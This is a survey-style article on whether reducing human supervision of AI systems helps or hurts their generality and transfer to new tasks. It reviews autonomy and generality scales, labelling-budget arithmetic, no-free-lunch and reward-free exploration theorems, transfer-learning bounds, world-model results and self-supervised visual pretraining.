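# Autonomy and generality in AI: does reducing supervision help or hurt transfer to new tasks?

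## What autonomy and generality mean, and when two goals are opposed

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is more autonomous the less human supervision it needs, and more general the wider the range of tasks it can do at a stated level of performance. Many researchers want both. The organisers of AEGAP-19 (2019), a workshop on the subject, called creating autonomous agents with human-level general intelligence "the original grand dream of AI". It is less clear whether progress towards one helps or hinders progress towards the other, and both answers look plausible at first.

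A broad learner should need less help with each new task because it can draw on more of what it already knows. Someone who reads French and Spanish, for example, needs fewer Italian lessons than someone who reads neither. Yet the machines that people have left to work alone have often been narrow ones, such as Go programs and driverless taxis. A chatbot will attempt tasks as different as a tenancy letter and a sorting algorithm, but the person who asked usually reads the result before relying on it.

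### Supervision in training and in use

Supervision is any human input that steers a system, either while it learns or while it works. Training autonomy is how little supervision a system needs to learn, and operational autonomy is how little it needs to do its job. A thermostat has no training autonomy, since an engineer fixed everything it does, but it has high operational autonomy because it runs for years with nobody watching. A language model may have learned from billions of unlabelled pages and still have little operational autonomy because a user approves its every action.

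When developers call a system "unsupervised", they usually mean that one kind of human input has gone. To audit such a claim, one has to ask about the others too:

- who picks the data the system learns from, and who filters it
- who sets the tasks it practises on
- who supplies the labels, demonstrations or rewards
- who checks whether an attempt succeeded (the verifier, which may be a person, a program or the model itself)
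- who can stop or correct the system while it works

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, improved by playing against itself, but calling it self-taught would leave out what people contributed. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) points out that it also learned from the games of professional players, and that people still had to start and end its matches, deal with technical faults and make sure it followed tournament protocol. People also chose its only task, Go. Self-play replaced only much of the human work of supplying opponents and practice games.

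In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) list similar human jobs in current AI. They describe an assembly line on which engineers and data scientists collect and curate the data, design the scores that training raises or lowers, and settle the order of the training stages by trial and error. Once released, a model learns essentially nothing from its own experience, and if conditions change, experts have to rebuild it with new data. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik have a reason to stress how much people do by hand, since they propose their own architecture as a replacement, but their list is useful whether or not one accepts that proposal.

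### The main ways of training

Pretraining is a long first phase of learning on a large, generic dataset, labeled or unlabeled, before developers adapt the model to particular uses. When the data is unlabeled, the method is usually self-supervised learning, in which the model predicts parts or versions of the data itself. Dupoux and colleagues write this as a task generator G that turns each raw sample x into an input and a target, (x_in, x_tar) = G(x). Training then adjusts the model to minimize its average error in predicting the target. For text, the input might be the sentence so far and the target the next word. This requires no hand-written labels, but people still have to choose the data and design G, which typically takes considerable expertise and careful tailoring to each domain.

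Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains an existing model to imitate worked examples, such as questions paired with good answers. People provide the supervision through these examples, which they write or select from another model's output.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error on a reward. The model makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and a verifier scores it. In the standard formulation, the model learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards over a task's steps, with later rewards counting for less. People have to specify what counts as a right answer, though they don't have to demonstrate one. Dupoux and colleagues observe that well-specified rewards are rare in natural settings. RL also tends to need a very large number of attempts.

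In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself or on tasks that it or its copies generate. This suits a game like Go, where the rules determine the winner. The rules are still human input, but people only had to supply them once.

### Breadth is not transfer

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. Transfer is the effect that training on some tasks has on performance on others, and it can be positive or negative. A developer can build a general system without any transfer by collecting labels for a thousand tasks and training on all of them, but this takes a thousand tasks' worth of supervision. Generality reduces the need for supervision only if some of what the system learns on earlier tasks carries over to later ones.

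The kind of test therefore matters. In-domain tests use new cases of the kind the system trained on, such as fresh algebra problems for a model trained on algebra, so a good score on them provides very little evidence about transfer. Out-of-domain tests use tasks of a different kind. Zero-shot tests use a task for which the system has seen no training examples.

### Two scales and what they leave out

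The best-known grading scheme comes from *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It grades performance from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman". It classes a system as "narrow" if it does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" if it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Autonomy has a separate scale of six levels.

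Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees, and gave it six levels as well. They adapted their autonomy scale from the car industry's levels of driving automation. In their scale, the "principal" is whoever directs the system.

| Level | Morris and colleagues: autonomy | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Acts only as the principal dictates | No ability in any domain |
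| 1 | Tool: automates small sub-tasks under full human control | Automates one task | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives |
| 2 | Consultant: has a substantial role, only when a person calls on it | Automates a range of tasks; principal stays ready to take over | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Collaborator: works with a person as an equal | Does most tasks; principal gives input on critical decisions | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
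| 4 | Expert: leads, with human guidance | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Agent: fully autonomous | Does all tasks without oversight | All human cognitive tasks |

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 scheme does not specify which tasks count towards generality, whether any are compulsory, or what share a system must pass, though they guess that the share will be very high but below 100 per cent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions of AGI, adds that the scheme has no fixed procedure for changing its levels or benchmarks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) tries to fill some of these gaps with a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities, arguing that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The 2023 scheme also does not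 require physical tasks, which makes it hard to apply to robots.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels have a different weakness when used to test whether autonomy and generality conflict. The lower levels of their autonomy scale depend on the number of tasks, from one to a range to most. A system that moves from level 1 to level 3 has therefore also become broader in some sense, so autonomy and generality will tend to rise together because of how the levels are worded. Their generality scale combines breadth with transfer at level 1 but leaves transfer out of the higher levels. A system that mastered five domains using a separate set of labels for each gets the same grade as one that learned two and transferred the skill to the other three.

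They rated four actual systems. Waymo's driverless taxi scored 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 scored 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, which looks like a trade-off. AlphaGo scored 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that could operate software tools, scored 3 for both. In three of the six possible pairs, one system is more autonomous and the other more general. In one pair, Waymo leads AlphaGo on both scales, and the remaining two pairs tie on one scale. The ratings don't show a consistent trade-off, but four hand-picked systems are limited evidence, and developers have long since replaced both chatbots.

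Morris and colleagues think rising capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy without determining which level people choose. They expect a general system to unlock a given level at a lower overall grade than a narrow one, because general systems are uneven and may be much better at some tasks than their grade suggests. For full autonomy they list only general systems at the 99th percentile or above, partly because a machine without continuous oversight must know when to ask for help, an ability they count as part of generality. These predictions are informed guesswork, and restricting full autonomy to general systems seems inconsistent with their remark that a car able to drive itself anywhere would probably be a narrow AI.

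Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, go further in separating autonomy from ability. They treat autonomy as a design decision and grade it by what is left for the user to do: operate, collaborate, consult, approve or observe. A strong agent that must consult its user before each action therefore has low autonomy, while a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background unwatched. This is a sensible account of what designers permit, but operational autonomy, as defined above, concerns what a system can do *well* unsupervised, which can differ from what it is allowed to do.

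A more direct measure is how often people have to intervene. In their survey of agent evaluation in *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) collect two such figures, the number of human interventions per task and the number per step. Suppose one agent needs one correction in every ten-step task and another needs one in every thousand-step task. They have the same rate per task, but their rates per step differ by a factor of a hundred. Reports of either figure should also list the tasks, since an operator can improve both figures by giving the agent easier work.

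### Three meanings of "trade-off"

People who say that autonomy and generality trade off may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

An impossibility claim is a claim that, beyond some point, no system can have more of both autonomy and generality. Only a theorem or something close to it could establish this, and a single counterexample would disprove it.

A more modest budget claim is that, with a fixed number of labels, chips or hours of testing, whatever a developer uses for one property is not available for the other. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the budget fixed and vary how it is divided. The claim can be true every year for a decade while both properties improve, because budgets grow.

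A still weaker claim, about present methods, is that the techniques people now use sacrifice one property for the other, though another technique might not. This would be true, for example, if RL on a narrow reward made models worse at unrelated work, and it would stop being true once somebody found a fix. These claims are easy to confuse. A taxi firm's decision to keep its cars in one city is evidence about its methods and budget, but not about what is possible.

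Whether a budget claim is right can depend on the number of tasks. Suppose a specialist system needs 10,000 human labels for each task, while a generalist needs 1,000,000 labels once for its initial training and then 100 for each task. Suppose also that both end up performing equally well.

| Number of tasks | Labels for specialists | Labels for the generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,100 |
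| 10 | 100,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 101 | 1,010,000 | 1,010,100 |
| 102 | 1,020,000 | 1,010,200 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,100,000 |

The totals are equal where 10,000n = 1,000,000 + 100n, which is just above 101 tasks. Below that number the generalist needs more supervision in total, and above it less, but from the first task it needs only a hundredth as many labels for each new task. Someone who downloads the finished generalist counts only those 100 labels per task, while the laboratory that built it also counts the initial million. They could therefore disagree about whether generality saves supervision, even though both count correctly.

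In general, the crossing point is the number of labels needed for initial training divided by the number saved per task, and experiments can measure both. If pretraining on unlabelled data reduced the initial requirement to 10,000 labels, the generalist would be ahead from the second task. If transfer were poor, so that each new task still took 9,000 labels, the totals would not be equal until the thousandth task. If transfer were negative, so that each task took more than 10,000 labels, the generalist would always need more in total. The example also assumes that labels are the only form of supervision. There is no agreed way to convert an hour spent watching a robot into labels, and reducing supervision during training may mean more oversight is needed later.

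### Two starting positions

Kristinn Thórisson, a computer scientist at Reykjavik University and one of AEGAP-19's organisers, argued in 2017 that the two goals belong together. In his view, a general learner able to adapt itself becomes more autonomous as the tasks it can learn, the skills it can apply to a task and the environments it can manage grow more diverse. He reasoned that the designers of a narrow machine choose its inputs, the range of those inputs and its goal, and the machine has no means of working out what matters in a situation they did not foresee. Engineers then have to redesign it, and each redesign is a form of supervision. A machine that could learn the new task would not need to be redesigned.

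Large language models have clearly disproved Thórisson's claim that artificial neural networks could learn only a single task. His complaint that developers switch learning off at release has held up better, since Dupoux and colleagues repeat it nine years later. The larger problem is that he describes how a general learner would behave, but not how much supervision it would take to make one. In the invented example, that supervision was the million labels.

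The opposing position is that limiting what a machine does makes it easier to leave unsupervised. Without an overseer to catch errors, the machine has to be reliable in every situation it meets, including rare ones. The fewer kinds of situation there are, the more thoroughly its builders can test them. Designers can therefore raise operational autonomy without making the system more capable. Feng and colleagues note that a not very capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-scoped tasks. Some definitions of autonomy include such a limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, treats autonomy as the degree to which people delegate choices to a system within a specified operating envelope. A close equivalent for driverless cars is the operating domain, the places and conditions in which a machine may work with no human in charge.

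*Assured autonomy* (2025) makes a related argument from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and allocation, that "greater autonomy demands more structure". Autonomous systems act fast and at scale, which magnifies small errors. Unlikely conditions can also account for most of the harm, so good average performance is weak evidence of safety. Structure here includes more than a narrow task. It also covers clear rules about who may decide what, and records that people can inspect afterwards. A broad system could in principle have such rules and records.

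*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) places accuracy and generality on a frontier. Its examples of high accuracy are classical predictive models, such as one that scores credit risk and isn't expected to do other tasks, like summarising an earnings call. The frontier is a conceptual sketch, and accuracy stands in for autonomy only on the assumption that people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. This part of the argument would fail if a general model scored credit more accurately than the specialised one. The essay *Keep the Future Human* ranks systems that are autonomous but not general among the least problematic kinds of AI. That is a judgement about risk, and it would hold even if systems that are both autonomous and general were easy to build.

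Thórisson was mostly concerned with unfamiliar tasks, which a narrow machine cannot do at all. Those who would narrow the task are mostly concerned with familiar ones, where builders can test a specialized system until they trust it. The two sides disagree outright about a broad system working unsupervised on a task it has never been tried on. Thórisson's view is that its breadth gives it a chance of coping, while the other side thinks untested tasks are the ones that someone should supervise.

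## What learning theory proves about preparing for unknown tasks

The "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s come closest to ruling out a broad system that copes unaided with tasks nobody has tried it on. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, averaged over every possible problem weighted equally, all methods of learning from labelled examples are equally accurate on examples they have not seen. For yes-or-no questions that accuracy is 50 per cent. The following year he and William Macready proved a counterpart for search and optimisation.

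Suppose, for example, that a learner knows the labels of five inputs and has to guess the yes-or-no labels of three more. If all eight ways to label those three are equally likely, any guess gets one and a half right on average. The five known labels don't help, because they are equally compatible with all eight labelings. A learner that beats chance on some labelings falls below it on others by the same total. Another version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't average over tasks, shows that for every learner there is some task on which it will very probably do badly while a different learner does perfectly.

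Engineers have often taken this as a reason to build a separate learner for each problem. A learner needs an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that favour some patterns over others, and on this reading an expert must choose suitable assumptions for each problem. Generality would then require an expert's judgement for every new task.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the average is over the wrong problems. They measure the Kolmogorov complexity of data, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Almost no possible strings can be compressed much. At any length, at most about one string in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string. Real data is far more regular. When Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables on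 various subjects, the labels shrank so much that they could hardly have been drawn uniformly at random. The no-free-lunch average is therefore almost entirely over noise, which nobody needs a learner to predict.

Neural networks also seem to prefer simple patterns, even outside the field their designers had in mind. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables about advertising clicks and flight delays into images and fed them to networks designed for photographs, which still generalised. Language models favoured simple number sequences over complex ones, even when their weights were random. Such a preference pays off because simple rules are harder to fit by accident. With probability 1 − δ, a rule's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on n training cases by at most

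√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule. For a 1,000-bit rule, 100,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, this comes to about six percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues also found that a program can try out many learners and keep whichever scores best on held-out data, with little loss from the extra choice. A machine can therefore take over the expert's job of picking a learner.

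This means the no-free-lunch theorems can't support an impossibility claim, but it is much weaker evidence that learning will transfer. People had already found the datasets worth collecting, and the bound covers new cases of the same kind as the training cases. A learner could have the right general preference for simplicity and still fail badly at a task that depends on facts it has never encountered. Nobody can exactly compute K or Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor built on the same idea, though self-play is one proposed way to approximate the latter.

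### Exploring before anyone names a goal

Theorists can quantify how much practice generality requires in a simplified world. The world has S states, and an agent can take any of A actions in each. Each action leads to a next state with probabilities that the agent does not know at first and that may differ from step to step. An episode lasts H steps. A goal is a reward function that gives between 0 and 1 at each step, so the total reward for an episode is at most H. The agent succeeds if its policy's expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. Its practice is measured by the number of episodes it uses.

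An agent that practises with one known goal needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that first explores without any reward. The agent is then given a reward function, which may be the hardest one possible, and must produce a good policy without further practice. This is a fair model of training autonomy, since no human steers the exploration, and being ready for any reward is an extreme form of generality.

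During exploration, the algorithm sets its own goals by creating, for each state and step, an artificial reward for being in that state at that step, and it learns a policy for getting there. It can ignore states that no policy has a significant chance of reaching, since they hardly affect the total reward. It then repeatedly runs a policy chosen at random from those it has learned, records what happens, and estimates the transition probabilities by counting. Once it has a real reward function, it uses those estimates to plan.

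Jin and colleagues proved that about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough when ε is small, and that any algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε². The bounds have different powers of H, but both grow in proportion to S², whereas the number of episodes needed for a single known goal grows only in proportion to S.

The extra factor of S arises because the agent must learn in full detail where each action leads. For one known goal, it needs only the average value of the states that follow each action, but for arbitrary goals it needs the probability of every possible next state, because a later goal may reward any combination of them. Jin and colleagues' proof starts with a problem in which each action leads to one of many end states with almost equal probability. Each small difference in probability matters under some reward function, so an agent preparing for all rewards must measure them all. The proof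 then places many copies of this problem at the ends of a branching tree. A later goal may reward visits to any one copy, so the agent has to solve every copy in advance. The number of copies and the number of end states both grow with S, which gives S².

Most users do not need an agent that is ready for every conceivable goal. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) studies a limited list of goals, whose length can be up to any fixed power of S, A and H. The agent still sees no rewards while exploring, and the only other condition on the goals is that nobody chooses them based on the data it collects. When ε is small enough, the number of episodes needed falls to about SAH³/ε², the same as for one goal known from the start.

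Preparing for a fixed list of goals takes much less data than preparing for every possible goal, because random samples rarely mislead about any one goal. To keep the overall probability of a badly wrong answer below δ across m goals, the agent needs a probability of at most δ/m for each, and the required sample grows only with the logarithm of m. A million goals add about 14 to that logarithm. But the number of meaningfully different goals in the whole space is exponential in S, so its logarithm is proportional to S and the extra factor of S returns. With that many goals available, someone who chose a goal after seeing the data would find one on which the estimates happened to be wrong.

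*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) settles how much exploration an agent needs to prepare for every goal. It changes the earlier puzzle so that the agent can wait at the start and the odds depend on when it leaves. The agent then has about H times as many things to learn, which raises the lower bound to S²AH³/ε². The best existing algorithms already match this bound.

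They also dealt with the condition that ε be "small enough", which turns out to matter a great deal. Li and colleagues' method has a second cost, of about S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε, that swamps the first unless ε is minute. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm reduces it to S²AH⁴/ε. Take a world with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps:

| The agent must be ready for | Episodes, up to constants and logarithms | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.00001 |
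|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known goal | SAH³/ε² | 10⁹ | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |
| A fixed list of goals | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε | 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Every goal | S²AH³/ε² | 10¹² | 10¹⁶ | 10²⁰ |

Preparing for every goal takes 1,000 times as much data as preparing for one known goal, at every accuracy. Preparing for a fixed list of goals avoids most of that extra data only when the required accuracy is very high. At ε = 0.1, an error of 1 per cent of the largest possible reward, the guarantee for a list is no better than the guarantee for every goal. The list reduces the data needed by a factor of S/(1 + SHε), which reaches half its maximum at ε = 1/(SH), or 0.0001 in this case. With Li and colleagues' method, the equivalent point would be around 10⁻¹⁵. Ridel and Cohen acknowledge a remaining gap between the best algorithm and the best lower bound at low accuracy, so a method that needs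 less data may exist.

According to these results, an agent can train without a goal and still be prepared for every goal, but this takes S times as much practice as training for one known goal. An agent that started afresh for each new goal would have used as many episodes after 1,000 goals as the agent that prepared for everything, and someone would have had to supply a reward before every round of practice. How much this matters depends on how long an episode takes. At one second each, 10⁹ episodes take about 32 years and 10¹² take about 32,000 years, which might be feasible across many simulators but not on a physical robot.

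### Skills learned without a reward

An agent can also prepare by learning a set of behaviours, called skills, and trying them out once it is given a goal. One common method trains the skills to be as easy as possible to identify from the states the agent visits. Formally, it maximises the mutual information between skills and states.

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time the policy spends in each state, with later time counting for less. The achievable points fill a shape with flat sides and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, a policy at one of the corners is best, and every corner is best for some such reward.

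The method puts each skill at a corner, so every skill is the best possible response to some goal, but it cannot cover every corner. With S states, it learns at most S distinct skills (barring coincidences in the geometry), while the shape may have as many as Aˢ corners. With ten states and two actions, that means at most 10 skills and up to 1,024 corners. The number of skills is limited because they must all be equally far from their own average. That average has S − 1 free coordinates and the common distance is one more unknown, so S skills determine all the unknowns, and another skill would generally not be at the same distance. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' examples with three states, the method finds only two skills.

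The average of the skills is nevertheless the best starting point in a worst-case sense. Suppose an agent starts with some distribution of time over states, learns its goal and then adapts. Its loss is the reward it still misses plus a penalty for how far its distribution had to move, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another). Starting from the skills' average keeps the largest loss that any goal could cause as small as possible. Pushing the skills apart is mathematically the same as pulling their average towards the policy furthest from it, which reduces the furthest the agent might have to move.

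The theorem is limited by its model of adaptation, which Eysenbach and colleagues call idealised. They assume that the agent can move directly from one distribution of states to another, whereas a real agent changes its parameters and has to explore to discover which states it then reaches. The model also ignores the limits of what a real network can represent. Earlier experiments had found that such skills speed up later learning, so the case for using them in practice does not rest on this theorem alone. But the agent still needs a reward after pretraining, and usually some more learning. The reward-free explorer needs no further practice because it keeps estimates of how the whole world works, and it can use them to build a policy for a goal that none of its exploratory policies suits.

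### Many related tasks

Assuming that an opponent picks the worst goal is a harsh standard, because future tasks often resemble current ones and labels from one task can help with another. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) described a learner in an "environment" of related tasks, such as telling each letter of the alphabet from the others. A person would normally supply the inductive bias, for example by writing software that straightens tilted letters first, but Baxter's learner extracts it from the tasks.

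For a neural network that learns features shared by t tasks, the number of examples needed per task is on the order of a + b/t. Here a is the number needed when the right features are already known, and b measures how large a set of features the learner has to search. If a is 100 and b is 10,000, one task alone takes about 10,100 examples, while 100 tasks learned together take about 200 each. Baxter also proved that the features will probably suit new tasks from the same environment once the number of training tasks is on the order of b, a demanding 10,000 in this example. An earlier experiment by Baxter and Peter Bartlett did better than such a bound might suggest. They trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

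Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, replaced the random draw of tasks with a direct condition on how varied they are. In their model every task applies the same function h to the input, to extract features, and then its own function f to turn those features into an answer. The learner fits h on t training tasks with n examples each, then keeps h fixed and fits only f on m examples of a new task. Its error on the new task, beyond the best achievable, is of the order of

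(1/ν) · √((C_h + t·C_f) / (n·t)) + √(C_f / m).

C_h and C_f measure how complex the shared and the task-specific functions can be, and ν measures the diversity of the training tasks. The first term is the error from imperfect features, and the second is the error from having few examples of the new task.

In a simple linear example, the input has 1,000 measurements, h combines them into ten features, and each task is a weighted sum of those features. Someone learning a new task from scratch has to estimate 1,000 weights, while someone who already has good features has to estimate only ten and so needs roughly a hundredth as many examples.

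Whether the learned features are good depends on how diverse the training tasks are. If all the training tasks depend on the same three features out of ten, the data contains no information about the other seven, so training doesn't help with a new task that needs them. In that case ν is zero and the bound is useless, however many examples each task has. When ν is above zero, halving it means that each training task needs four times as many examples to keep the first term the same. Extra examples of the new task don't reduce that term, because the learner has stopped adjusting h.

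*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) applies the same notion of diversity to how transformers, the networks behind current language models, learn from examples in their prompts. Transfer worked better when the target task was close to the training tasks. Training on a few tasks with unlimited data could reduce the training error to zero but still leave transfer weak. In this analysis, transfer may also fail on prompts longer than any in training.

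Together these results give fairly strong support to the idea that breadth reduces the supervision each new task needs. Breadth alone does not reduce total supervision, because all n × t training examples need labels, as did the generalist's initial million. Someone also has to choose the training tasks, and a careful choice of varied ones can replace many labels. Experiments are needed to measure how much the choice of training environments matters for real agents. The guarantees also assume that all tasks share the same distribution of inputs and that the learner can represent the true features. Nobody has to check those assumptions task by task during training, but a system with no supervisor depends on them holding for each new task it takes on.

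### Long-range goals and models of the world

The theorems so far concern how a learner can prepare. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead start with an agent that already reaches many goals and work out what it must have learned.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Richens and colleagues use the term narrowly, for an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

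The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and does not act at random. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. An agent has failure rate δ if, on every goal of depth up to d, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

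Anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can then estimate every P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, a questioner offers the agent a series of bets. For example, a stiff door might open on 70 per cent of pushes, though the questioner does not know this. The agent must press a green or red button, then push the door 100 times. It succeeds if it pressed green and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than k times. A competent agent presses red when k is low and green when k is high. The questioner repeats the test for every k, sees the choice switch near 70, and infers that the door opens with a probability of about 0.7. An agent without this information could not bet well for every k.

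For a transition with P = 0.5, an observer can estimate P to within about 0.075 from the behaviour of an agent with a 10 per cent failure rate on goals of depth 101. The estimate is about as accurate for an agent with a 90 per cent failure rate if its goals are ten times as deep. The result holds however the agent was built or trained, so it covers "model-free" agents, which are trained to act but not explicitly to predict. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit internal model. The theorem allows agents to lack an explicit model, but under its assumptions a general agent's behaviour must still encode the same information.

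Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their trained agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, which violates the theorem's main condition. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank with the square root of the depth the agents could handle, as the theorem would suggest. The environment is very small, but the result matters because real agents also do well on some goals and fail on others.

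*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since dropped two of the assumptions. The conclusion still holds for agents that see only part of the state, and for agents that act at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. Randomising might have let an agent get by with less knowledge, just as randomised algorithms can test whether a number is prime using simpler mathematics than the deterministic method needs. The paper also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, each offering a choice between only two sequences.

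Working unaided for long periods and handling a broad range of tasks both depend, to some extent, on detailed knowledge of the environment's transition probabilities. Jin and colleagues showed that an agent must acquire this kind of knowledge to be ready for every goal, and Richens and colleagues showed that an agent that reaches many long-range goals has it. Once an agent has an accurate model, it could in principle plan for any other well-defined goal without new task-specific data. This is the best theoretical support for Thórisson's view that generality and autonomy belong together.

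The theorem, however, applies only to agents that can achieve a wide range of goals, including ones that take many steps. An agent with one long goal could follow a memorised script, and a thermostat can run alone for a long time without a model of the house. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for every single-step goal while its choices give no useful bounds on any transition probability. An agent therefore needs a world model to be general over long tasks, but not to work alone for a long time on a narrow one.

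Reliability is a bigger problem. The failure rate δ is measured relative to the best possible agent, so an agent with δ = 0 may still fail often on a hard goal. An agent with δ = 0.9 also contains an accurate model if its goals are deep enough, though nobody could sensibly leave it unsupervised. The model may also leave out rare events. For a transition that happens once in 1,000 tries, if an agent has a 10 per cent failure rate at depth 101, the theorem guarantees its estimate of P only to within about 0.005, nearly five times the true value. Richens and colleagues point out that such an agent need not have learned these transitions at all. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the rare events that matter most when nobody is supervising.

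Moving to a new environment takes even more knowledge. Suppose a warning light and an engine fault always appear together in one factory. An agent that knows this can plan well there, but in a factory where the light is broken, it also needs to know which one causes the other. Richens and Tom Everitt had previously shown that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned the causes. Combining the two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in a familiar one.

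### From small worlds to large trained models

These theorems are hard to apply to large neural networks, partly because S can be enormous. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, so S² is about 10⁶⁰. No agent could practise that much, yet networks do learn from far larger images. The bound is correct, but it covers the worst possible world, in which no state resembles any other and experience in one is useless in the next. The no-free-lunch average has the same weakness. Later work has extended reward-free exploration to worlds with some kinds of structure, but how much structure a real environment has is an empirical question.

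The transfer bounds are hard to apply to language models for different reasons. Calculating ν requires knowing the true features that all the model's tasks share, and nobody knows them. The bounds also assume that training finds the best fit to the data, which no one can guarantee for a large network, and that every task draws on the same inputs, although translation and bookkeeping, for example, have very different ones. A large bound would not be evidence against transfer, because it is only an upper limit on the error and the actual error could be much smaller.

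The world-model theorem proves that an agent's behaviour contains certain information, but not that the agent plans with it, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that the agent can reach any state from any other, and Cifuentes keeps this assumption. It rules out irreversible mistakes, but a software agent can delete the only copy of a file and a robot can fall down the stairs. Preventing such mistakes is a large part of a human overseer's job.

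None of the models includes an overseer. They include only the numbers of examples, episodes and goals used in training, and a measure of the finished policy, either its average reward or its chance of success. They can therefore be used to quantify what autonomy in training requires, at least in small worlds, but they have no variable for the time someone spends watching a system at work.

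## Pretraining without labels compared with pretraining on labels

Tripuraneni and colleagues' bounds assume that people have labelled every training example, but self-supervised learning does not need these labels. If its features transfer as well as those learned from labels, developers can reduce supervision during training without losing generality. Researchers have tested this by pretraining networks with and without labels and comparing their performance on new tasks. The results differ across photographs, molecules and laser scans of forests.

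### Learning from unlabelled pictures

Early self-supervised methods set a network puzzles, such as reassembling a picture from shuffled pieces, colouring it in, or guessing how far someone had rotated it, as Munia, Nayla and colleagues recount in *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026). Most newer methods either match altered views of one picture or fill in hidden parts of it. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, describe a vision model from Meta that does both. The matching works roughly like this:

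1. Software cuts two large crops and eight small ones from a picture.
2. Two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher, process different crops. Each assigns probabilities to a long list of categories that have no names or preset meanings.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities for one crop move closer to the teacher's probabilities for another crop of the same picture.
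4. The teacher's weights θₜ then move slightly towards the student's weights θₛ, by the rule θₜ ← τθₜ + (1 − τ)θₛ.

Yue, Puliti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a foundation model for forest point clouds*, applied a similar method to laser scans of trees, with τ = 0.994. The teacher then moves 0.6 per cent of the way toward the student at each step, so it is a slowly changing average of past students. The two networks could match perfectly by producing the same output for every picture, a failure called collapse. To prevent this, DINOv3's training also pushes the features of different pictures apart.

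The student sees a picture with some patches hidden and has to match the teacher's output for those patches. Masked autoencoders, another common design, predict the missing pixels instead. In both designs, a network can fill in a missing wheel better if it has learned what cars look like, even without being given the label "car".

### Measuring transfer

In the strictest test of the features, researchers freeze the network's weights and train only a simple classifier on top, often one that computes a weighted sum of the features. This measures what the features already contain. In full fine-tuning, they adjust every weight, which measures whether pretraining gave the network a good starting point for learning the new task. They can run either test with thousands of labelled examples or a few dozen.

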